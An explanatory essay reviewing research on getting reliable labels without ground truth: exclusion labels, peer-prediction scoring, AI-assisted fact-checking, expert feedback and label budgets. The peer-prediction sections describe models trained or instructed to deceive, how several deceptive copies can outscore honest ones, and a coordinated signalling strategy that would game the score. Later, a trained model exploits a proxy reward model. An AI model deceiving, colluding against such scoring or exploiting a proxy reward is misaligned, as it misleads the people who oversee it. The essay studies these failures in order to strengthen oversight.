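A cardiologist who can't diagnose a difficult case may still be certain that the problem isn't the heart. Yin and colleagues' method combines many such judgements on multiple-choice questions that have exactly one right option.

Suppose each question has K options, and a specialist excludes one wrong option, with every wrong option equally likely. If the model answered correctly, its answer can't be the excluded one. If it answered wrongly, its answer matches the excluded option with probability 1/(K − 1). For a model with accuracy A, the average share of matches is therefore (1 − A)/(K − 1), which gives

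accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × share of answers that match the excluded option

With four options and 12% of answers matching the excluded option, the accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.12 = 64%. Yin and colleagues write the same formula as (K − 1)q − (K − 2), where K is the number of options and q is the share of answers that avoid the excluded one. Here q is 0.88, which again gives 3 × 0.88 − 2 = 0.64.

The researchers assign one specialist to each option, pick a specialist at random for each question, and ask only whether her option is the answer. If she says no, that option is excluded. If she says yes, the question has a full label. Picking at random, instead of letting specialists choose what to exclude, makes every wrong option equally likely to be excluded. For 1,000 questions with four options each, this produces about 750 exclusions and 250 full labels.

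### How many exclusions replace a full label

An exclusion contains much less information than a full label. To match the precision of one full label, a requester needs

1 + (K − 2)/A

exclusions. That is about four for a model that gets 64% of four-option questions right, but 71 for a model that gets 20% of sixteen-option questions right.

Yin and colleagues tested the method with GPT-5-nano on several benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) and MedQA (medical exam questions). The table gives averages over three runs, with the typical error of a single run after the ± sign.

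| | MMLU-Pro, ten options | MedQA, four options |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 78.0% | 92.7% |
| Estimate from 300 full labels | 78.3% ± 2.4 | 92.9% ± 1.5 |
| Estimate from 300 exclusions | 77.0% ± 8.0 | 92.7% ± 2.7 |
| Estimate from 300 full labels plus K − 1 exclusions for each | 78.0% ± 1.8 | 91.9% ± 1.1 |

The estimates are about right on average, but each exclusion adds little precision. On MMLU-Pro, adding 2,700 exclusions to the 300 full labels reduced the typical error only from 2.4 points to 1.8. The method did worst on Japanese company reports, which the model had to sort into 16 industries. The model was right about 20% of the time, but the estimate from exclusions was 10.8%, with a typical error of 16.5 points.

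Asking several specialists about the same question may work just as well as asking one specialist per question. For the model with 64% accuracy, one specialist answer on each of 1,000 questions gives a typical error of about 2.3 points. The requester could instead keep asking about each question until a specialist says "yes" or only one option is left. With four options this takes 2.25 answers on average, so 1,000 answers give about 444 full labels, and the typical error is the same. From the full labels, the requester also learns which of the model's answers were right. Asking one specialist per question makes more sense when it is hard to get several specialists to look at the same case.

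Exclusions can also guide improvements to a system. Yin and colleagues used them to score candidate workflows, which are sequences of prompts and model calls designed by another program. The resulting workflows beat hand-designed ones on science questions, mathematics problems and medical abstracts. On the abstracts, one search program reached 67.8% accuracy with the corrected score and 61.6% with q. Both scores rank workflows in the same order when computed on the same questions, so this gap probably reflects chance or how the program used the score values.

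No specialists took part in these experiments. The researchers generated the exclusions from the known answers, so the results confirm the arithmetic but don't show how well real specialists would do.

### When people choose what to exclude

In *CLImage*, Wang, Mai and colleagues (2023) showed Mechanical Turk workers a photograph with four randomly chosen labels and asked them to pick any one that was wrong. Across four datasets, between 2.8% and 5.2% of the labels that workers picked as wrong were right.

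The workers also preferred to exclude certain labels, often "airplane" and "automobile" in one dataset and "pizza" and "torch" in another, presumably because it is easy to tell when a picture doesn't show these. Their choices depended on the picture too, since they tended to exclude animals when it showed a vehicle. *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* (2026) describes the overall imbalance between labels as fairly low, with a ratio of about 1.56, but workers can still have a strong preference on particular pictures when the overall ratio is low.

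One program classified 64.2% of test pictures correctly after training on simulated, perfectly uniform exclusions, but only 34.8% after training on the workers' exclusions. Wang and colleagues found that the wrong exclusions harmed training more than the uneven choices did.

Uneven choices can badly distort accuracy estimates, though, because people tend to exclude obviously wrong options while models choose plausible ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option. Suppose a model answers four-option questions with 64% accuracy and always chooses the most plausible wrong option when it errs. If raters exclude that option only 10% of the time, the model's answer matches the excluded option on 3.6% of questions, and the formula gives an accuracy of 89%. If raters always exclude it, the share of matches is 36% and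 the formula gives −8%.

Picking specialists at random prevents this, even if all the model's mistakes are on tempting options. The specialists' own mistakes can still distort the estimate. Suppose they fail to recognise 12% of the cases that belong to their field, and these cases are no harder than others for the model. About 4% of the exclusions are then wrong, and the estimate falls from 64% to 58%. Correcting the estimate would require reference labels to measure the specialists' error rate.

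### Exclusions for open-ended answers

Open-ended questions don't come with a list of options, but Yin and colleagues suggest that some can be given one. When a service fails, for example, engineers responsible for different components can each say whether the fault is in theirs. Yin and colleagues accept that the method may not fit problems that are hard to divide in this way.

Groups of similar model outputs could serve as the options, but the right answer might not be among them. Suppose there are four options, all wrong, and a specialist excludes one at random. The excluded option will be the model's answer 25% of the time, so the formula gives an accuracy of 25% when the true accuracy is zero.

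For preference labels, one reliable exclusion is useful even without a complete list. In the missed-dose example, 60 answers fell into six groups of ten, and three of the groups were good. A pharmacist who rules out doubling the dose, and has no opinion on the rest, shows that those ten answers shouldn't be preferred to any of the other 50. Preferring each of the 50 to each of the ten gives 500 labels. If she is right, 300 of them correctly prefer a good answer to a bad one, 200 prefer one bad answer to another, and none prefers a bad answer to a good one.

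This method needs raters who know enough to reject something with confidence. An untrained rater may not know enough about medicines to do this, and if she rejects whatever sounds least professional, she reintroduces the error the method was meant to avoid.

### Scoring answers by what they predict

Peer prediction, an older idea from economics, rewards people for honest answers that nobody can check. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts it to language models.

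Qiu and colleagues introduce the idea in their slides with a puzzle. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. How many times does it turn? The right answer is four, though three seems obvious. Someone who knows that the answer is four can guess that many others will say three, while someone who says three is unlikely to expect four. People who know more can often predict the answers of people who know less, but not the other way round.

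In the adapted method, several models answer a question, and a small language model acts as the predictor. It estimates how likely one model's answer, A_t, is before and after reading another model's answer, A_s. The score for A_s is

log P(A_t given A_s) − log P(A_t)

added up over the answers it could help to predict. In one of the paper's examples, about a legal rule of evidence, a deceptive answer brought in a mind-reading specialist. After reading it, the predictor's log probability for another model's answer fell from −309.0 to −325.4, so the deceptive answer scored −16.4.

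Suppose, for example, that people answer many yes-or-no questions, each person is right 80% of the time with independent errors, and "yes" and "no" are equally common. Before reading anything, the predictor gives a 50% chance that Bob's answer is "yes". If Alice says "yes", the chance rises to 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. With natural logarithms, Alice scores ln(0.68/0.5) = 0.31 if Bob agrees with her and ln(0.32/0.5) = −0.45 if he doesn't.

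If Alice answers honestly, Bob agrees with her 68% of the time and she earns about 0.07 on average. She would average −0.07 if she answered randomly and −0.21 if she always reported the opposite of what she believes.

### What the incentive theorem requires

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning nobody can expect a higher score by being the only one to lie. They also prove that no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher average score. The main condition is a common prior, which means the participants and the predictor agree on how likely each combination of answers is.

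The proof works because an honest participant's average score equals the mutual information between her answer and the others' (how much one reveals about the other), and distorting an answer can't add information to it. But honest answers aren't the only ones that reach the maximum. If everyone reversed every answer and the predictor adapted to this, they would all still average 0.07. The same/different answers about the medicines had this weakness too, since they fitted equally well when the right and wrong groups were swapped. A predictor that treats "yes" as meaning yes helps to rule this out.

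People and models don't share all their beliefs, so a second theorem relaxes the assumption of a common prior. Participants and predictors can have different beliefs, provided those beliefs come from the same population and differ by a limited amount. With enough participants and predictors, it is very likely that nobody can expect to gain more than a small amount by lying while everyone else is honest. The intuition is that a lie tailored to one predictor's beliefs doesn't work well against a large and varied pool.

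Both theorems concern whether participants report what they believe, not whether those beliefs are true, so a sincere mistake counts as honest. Another problem, raised in the slides, is that someone with information that nobody else has gains nothing by revealing it, because it doesn't help to predict the others' answers. Qiu suggests a large and varied group here too, so that participants can't be sure they are the only ones who know something, but calls this more of a heuristic than a robust solution.

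### A tiny model as the predictor

For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first damaged Llama 3.1 8B by training it on deceptive answers. They then had four copies of the original model answer questions and instructed one copy to deceive. The predictor was SmolLM, which has 0.135 billion parameters, compared with Llama's 8 billion. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question became a preference pair for DPO training, so the method produced preference labels without a human rater.

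The original model answered 50.8% of the questions correctly. The longest deceptive training lowered its accuracy to 34.2%. Training on the peer-prediction pairs then raised it to 43.2%, recovering slightly more than half of the loss. Training on pairs based on a model judge's verdicts did worse, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

This result is impressive for such a small predictor, though three of the four answers to each question were honest. Peer-prediction training seems to have reversed a model's induced deception, but it had little effect on an ordinary model's accuracy.

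Qiu and colleagues also compared how well peer-prediction scores and model judges' scores distinguished honest answers from deceptive ones. Judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened, and still worked with participants more than 100 times larger than the predictor. The researchers compare the predictor to a juror who can't work out the case herself and has to rely on testimony, so an honest witness helps her a lot and a dishonest one misleads her badly.

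Size doesn't fully explain the results. In another test, the participants were an honest and a deceptive version of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A predictor with 0.36 billion parameters scored the honest version higher on 78.5% of questions, and one with 7 billion did so on 74.1%. But one with 3 billion did so on only 44.3%, which is worse than chance.

It is also easier to tell honest answers from deceptive ones than right answers from wrong ones. The table shows the correlation between each method's scores and whether an answer was correct. The participating models ranged from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

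| Parameters of the predictor or judge | 0.135bn | 0.36bn | 0.5bn | 1bn | 3bn | 7bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Model judge | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

With the two largest predictors, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Qiu and colleagues point out that even good scores tend to correlate weakly with a right-or-wrong outcome. That is fair, but it doesn't explain negative correlations. When they averaged scores over whole subjects, the correlation with accuracy was 0.50. It was about 0.80 for mathematics and 0.82 for biology, but 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge.

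### Answers that share a mistake

One objection to peer prediction is that answers can predict each other because they are similar, whether or not they are true. If most participants are honest, the method might just reward whoever resembles the majority.

Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction with three honest and three deceptive participants from three model families, so honest answers were no longer in the majority. Peer prediction still did better with smaller predictors. They found the same trend using a deceptive model that Wen and colleagues had trained on preference labels, so the result doesn't depend on instructions to lie.

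This is a good reply to the claim that the method only counts votes, but it is less convincing about shared mistakes. Models that make up false answers separately may give different ones, while honest models agree on the truth. But models that share a misconception would also agree with each other.

The method can also fail when many participants are deceptive. With four copies of Llama and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when two or more copies were deceptive. The deceptive copies had the same instructions but did not otherwise coordinate. With a 0.36-billion-parameter predictor, a participant usually scored higher by answering honestly, even when three of the four were deceptive, though direct comparisons of honest and deceptive participants gave mixed results.

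Real coordination could be worse, because participants can use a signal unrelated to the correct answer. Suppose everyone answers "yes" when the question has an even number of words and "no" otherwise, and the predictor learns the pattern. Each answer then reveals all the others, and everyone scores ln(1/0.5) = 0.69, ten times the honest average in the example with Alice and Bob. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only strategies based on a participant's own answer.

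Models can make the same mistakes without coordinating. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges, so the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Errors were more strongly correlated among the most accurate judges, including ones from different companies, so a pool of leading models may be less varied than it looks.

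Agreement still works well on some problems. In *LLMs as a Jury*, a group of models chose among 12 candidate answers to each reasoning problem. On the benchmark where this helped most, the group chose correctly 56.7% of the time, while the most common candidate was correct 36.7% of the time. The paper attributes the gain to the models making different mistakes. But *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* finds that polling many models usually doesn't make answers more truthful on questions without an easy check, including forecasts.

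A newer version of peer prediction depends even more directly on the group being right. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) scores each model's response by how much it helps predict the group's combined answer, then uses the scores to adjust how strongly the models learn from that answer. If the combined answer contains a shared mistake, training could reinforce it.

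### Peer prediction with human raters

Human raters could take the place of the models that answer the questions. Suppose they compare medical answers, and lay raters choose the more confident one 95% of the time. Suppose also that the confident answer is right in half of the comparisons and appears equally often as A and B. Two lay raters then agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of comparisons, so each scores 0.38 on average for helping to predict the other's labels. A pharmacist who is always right agrees with them only half the time, so her labels don't help to predict theirs and she scores 0.

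Everyone in this example is honest, so better incentives wouldn't help. For the pharmacist's labels to score well, other raters' labels would have to depend more on the facts than on tone. The pool would probably need several pharmacists, since the scoring doesn't reward knowledge that only one person has. Raters would also have to work separately and answer enough questions for the predictor to learn how each tends to answer. Qiu and colleagues gave the predictor three earlier questions with the participants' answers.

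*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* applies peer prediction to multiple-choice labels from crowd workers, to catch workers who get a language model to answer for them. Such workers are a particular problem for the method because answers from the same model can predict each other very well. In their slides, Qiu and colleagues suggest using a varied pool of people and models, partly to make coordination harder, but they don't report testing this.

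Open-ended text is less of an obstacle for peer prediction than for exclusions. The answers in Qiu and colleagues' experiments were typically 300 to 1,000 words, and the predictor scored the reasoning as well as the conclusion. But a single score for a long medical answer might not reflect one dangerous sentence, since most of the text may be easy to predict. Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, avoid this by splitting a draft summary into separate claims. They work out whether each source supports each claim, score the sources by peer prediction, and remove unreliable ones before rewriting the summary. This made the summaries more accurate. Raters could judge the claims in a medical answer in the same way, if enough of them knew something about each claim.

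Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing a predictor by trying several on a small set of questions with known answers. This seems essential because the correlation with correctness ranged from 0.19 to −0.16 depending on the predictor. The set would have to include questions that mislead most raters.

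## Do AI assistants and a few expert labels make raters reliable?

Exclusions and peer prediction work only if some raters know something about the question. If none do, a developer can give the raters an AI assistant, or buy a few expert judgements and try to use them to make the other labels more reliable.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested AI assistants on fact-checking, using 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, had given to real users. A typical sentence might state that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict became the reference label. The raters, recruited through the website Prolific, could search the web but had no particular skill at fact-checking.

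The researchers also trained a version of Gemini to do the same job. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they showed about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of runs that gave this verdict as the model's confidence.

Single raters were right 75.1% of the time. Majority votes were right 80.6% of the time according to the main text, or 84.7% according to an appendix. The model was right 87.7% of the time.

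### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

The model was more accurate than the raters overall, but less accurate on the sentences it was unsure about. Jain and colleagues therefore kept its verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and used the raters' majority vote otherwise. On the 280 sentences decided by vote, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Using the vote got about 30 more sentences right, which raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

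The researchers chose 0.62 because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain may be slightly overstated. The rule also misses any mistake the model makes with confidence. The figures imply that the model made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them on sentences that the rule did not send to a person.

### Evidence helps more than verdicts

Jain and colleagues then tried nine forms of help, each with a different group of raters. Some raters saw only search results, and others also saw the quotations, the reasoning, the verdict or the model's confidence. One group saw two versions of the model's output that argued for opposite verdicts, a simple kind of debate.

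The table shows how often single raters were right about the 280 doubtful sentences. The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row.

| What raters saw | Model's verdict was right | Model's verdict was wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

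Raters over-relied on the model's verdict. Seeing it helped them a lot when it was right, but when it was wrong they did much worse than with no help. Only the combination of search results and quotations reliably improved overall accuracy, probably because raters still had to draw their own conclusions and because the model could find a useful web page even when it misread the page.

Over-reliance does more damage when a developer combines answers, because it leads raters to make the same errors rather than scattered ones. Suppose 15 raters vote on a sentence that the model got wrong, and each is right independently at the rate in the table. The majority is right 82% of the time without help, but only 35% of the time if the raters have seen the model's reasoning and verdict.

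Warning raters that the assistant could be misleading didn't solve this, and neither did money. In a further test, raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay for being at least 80% accurate, but those who saw a wrong verdict still did much worse than those without help. Debate avoided over-reliance but didn't improve accuracy, which was 64.9%. The model had no training in arguing both sides, and raters had twice as much to read as with any other form of help, so a better version might help.

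### Practised raters no longer gained

When raters had search results and quotations, their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining these votes with the model's confident verdicts gave the study's best overall accuracy, 91.3%. But people who had taken part before could join that experiment, so practice may explain some of the improvement over 89.3%.

A later round supports this explanation. Single raters without help were now right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Combining the model with raters gave 90.3% accuracy when the raters had no help and 90.5% when they saw search results and quotations, which is no real difference. Showing raters everything, including the verdict and the confidence score, lowered their accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

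An assistant that helps beginners can therefore hold them back a few weeks later. A developer who uses one has to keep comparing assisted raters with unassisted ones, which requires a steady supply of reference labels.

### Smaller gains on other tasks

A follow-up with the same lead researcher, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found much less benefit. Over 420 people answered questions about science, long texts, facts and whether someone was being deceptive. On the 952 test questions, people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time and GPT-5-mini's 68.9%. The best rule for choosing between them reached 69.3%, a gain of about four questions over GPT-5-mini alone, which could easily be chance.

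People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even perfect routing between them would have reached only about 78% accuracy. The model's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions these were. On the deception questions, it was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. A better guide would have been useful there, because people and the model made especially different mistakes on two of the three sets.

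Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, for the questions on which the model had the lowest confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. Most of the gain came on questions the model had answered correctly. Splitting questions into smaller ones helped with long texts but not with detecting deception. For example, when a chatbot's gardening advice might have had a hidden motive, the model's sub-questions covered gardening but not whether the chatbot was behaving suspiciously.

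Checking a wrong answer can also make people more confident in it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers GPT-4's answers to questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers could research the answers online, and half of them also got suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up. The suggestions gave no overall advantage. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, even when they were wrong.

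Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment in which people with a chatbot outperformed both people alone and the chatbot alone. They suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and copied the chatbot on the rest. This works well as long as people can answer some questions that the model can't, but it gives them no way to catch the model's mistakes on the questions they can't answer themselves.

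People can also trust a model too little. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) gave people statements to fact-check, along with GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each was true. When the estimate was confident, people would have done better by just following it, but they gave too much weight to what they already believed. The over-reliance in the Gemini experiment is consistent with this, because it concerned sentences where the model was unsure and often wrong. People seem to adjust their trust too little in either direction.

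Agarwal and colleagues found that the best arrangement was to use the model's answer when its confidence was high and give people the remaining cases. Showing those people the model's estimate as well added almost nothing.

### Is it worth keeping human raters?

The practical case against using human raters is strong for questions of fact. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o as the fact-checker, the best mix of people and model would be only negligibly more accurate than the model alone. They didn't run a new experiment with people, so the estimate assumes that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. RAND, a US research organisation, also reports that an automatic grader did as well as a small pilot group of non-experts, at a tiny fraction of the time and money.

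Jain and colleagues give several reasons to keep people involved. Models have uneven abilities, so a model that is better than people on average can still be worse on a group of questions that a developer can identify. People may also be harder to fool with tricks that work on a model. A sufficiently capable model might deliberately give misleading ratings, and society has much more experience guarding against dishonest people than against dishonest models. Finally, information about what people value comes from people, and their values change.

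The argument about values seems the most durable, though it supports asking people what they want more than asking them whether a drug dose is right. A model may eventually predict people's answers well enough to make most of the questions unnecessary, but a developer would still need some real answers to check the predictions. The worry about dishonest models is a reason for keeping independent checks, but a crowd that copies the model's verdict isn't independent. For technical outputs, experts will probably have to do the checking.

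### Written feedback from an expert

A developer who can afford only a few expert judgements can ask the experts for more than a score. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) train a model on scores from a proxy reward model, a cheap substitute for the expert. The proxy is a language model that reads an output, reasons about it and scores it.

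Training on the proxy's scores improves the outputs at first, but eventually the model exploits the proxy's weaknesses and the expert's scores fall. Ye and Benton therefore collect new written feedback from the expert on the model's latest outputs, use it to revise the proxy, and continue training. This feedback covers the weaknesses that the model has recently learned to exploit, which older labels would miss.

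They tried this on two tasks that have no answer key. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments for AI safety research. Stronger Claude models played the expert. To measure success, the researchers compared each method with training directly on the expert's scores, which takes on the order of 100,000 expert judgements:

share of the gain recovered = (score reached − starting score)/(score with direct expert training − starting score)

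For the stories, direct training raised the expert's score by 39 points out of 100, so recovering 80% of that gain means a rise of about 31 points.

| How the proxy learned from the expert | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 39% |
| A revised grading guide | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgements | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Retraining on less feedback | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
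| Retraining on more feedback | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Rewriting the proxy's instructions took little effort but had limited benefit, and for the research plans it was no better than leaving the proxy alone. Retraining the proxy on the expert's full comments worked much better. The comments mattered more than the scores. A proxy trained only on comments did as well as one trained on both, while one trained only on scores went wrong within 200 training steps after every update, even with the larger amount of feedback. Comments can identify specific faults, such as a plot that makes no sense or an experiment without a control group, that can't be worked out from a score of 62.

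Even with these savings, expert judgements would be expensive. The smallest version of retraining used 3,000 at the start and 1,500 more at each update. At $20 each, the first batch would cost $60,000. Retraining on only a small number of judgements initially made the story proxy agree less with the expert, so a few dozen would probably not have been enough.

A human expert might also be less consistent than a language model. In the experiment by Baig, Joren and Benton, human researchers barely agreed with each other about typical safety research proposals. Because the expert's score defines success here, the results can't show whether the expert was right or was persuaded by flawed plans.

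### Many cheap labels or a few good ones?

In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) compared ways to divide a labelling budget. They trained Llama 3 8B, which is now well out of date, to answer yes-or-no questions. Each correct label cost an imaginary $1, and each weak label, produced by a much smaller model, cost 10 cents. When they used both kinds, they trained on the weak labels first.

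With a budget of $65, buying only weak labels worked best and gave 70% accuracy. With $257, the best mix was about 90% weak labels, which gave 77%. With $4,097, buying only correct labels worked best and gave 87%. Weak labels were enough to teach the model roughly what the task was, but after a while more of them added little.

More capable models seemed to need fewer correct labels, presumably because they could already answer more of the questions and only had to learn what the developer was asking for. That favours expert labels as models improve. But small models made all the weak labels. A crowd may make different mistakes, such as preferring a confident tone, and a capable model could learn to imitate them.

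More recent work on reward models also favours quality. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had people carefully label a small set of comparisons. The labellers could use search engines, AI assistants and other tools, but could not leave the decision to the AI. Language models then labelled many more comparisons, using similar human-labelled examples as a guide. In each round, the researchers looked for new comparisons like those that the current reward model got wrong. Their best small reward models beat much larger open ones on standard tests, and a model trained on just 1.8% of the final data beat the previous best.

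### How to spend $1,000

Suppose, for illustration, that a crowd label costs $0.50 and an expert label costs $20. A developer with $1,000 can buy 2,000 crowd labels or 50 expert labels. For the price of having one expert compare two outputs, the developer can have 40 crowd workers compare them. The table uses an assumed expert accuracy of 90%.

| Crowd workers | Majority of 40 is right | One expert is right |
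|---|---|---|
| Each right 70% of the time, independently | over 99% | 90% |
| Each right 60% of the time, independently | about 90% | 90% |
| Each right 60% of the time, but all wrong together on 20% of comparisons | 80% | 90% |
| Each right 45% of the time, independently | about 26% | 90% |

The expert is better value than the crowd unless workers' errors are random and they are right more than about 60% of the time.

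The developer doesn't have to collect 40 labels for each comparison. For training a reward model, it is often better to label more comparisons a few times each, since random errors also average out across comparisons. For testing models, using very few raters per example is risky. According to the technology news site The Decoder, a Google study found that one to five raters per example are often too few to compare models reproducibly.

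The same trade-off applies when a developer wants to measure something, such as how often a new model's answers are better than the old model's. Suppose the true share is 60%. Crowd workers each label a different comparison and are right 70% of the time, and the developer knows this and corrects for it. With 2,000 labels, the estimate will typically be off by 2.8 percentage points. With 50 labels from an expert who is always right, it will typically be off by 6.9 points. The crowd is clearly better so far, but a shared preference for, say, longer answers adds a bias that the correction doesn't remove:

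typical error = √(bias² + random error²)

If the bias is more than about 6 points, the 50 expert labels give the better estimate. A budget of $10,000 shrinks both random errors by a factor of about three, so a bias of only 2 points is enough for expert labels to give the better estimate. Systematic error matters more as a developer's budget grows.

The developer can also split the budget, spending $500 on an expert to label 25 comparisons and $500 on 40 crowd workers to label each of the same 25. Suppose the developer picks the comparisons at random from a set where the crowd shares a mistake on 20%. If the expert is right, there is a 99.6% chance of finding at least one shared mistake among the 25, and the average is five. That is too few to measure precisely how often the crowd shares a mistake, but enough to show that buying more crowd labels for this kind of question would waste money.
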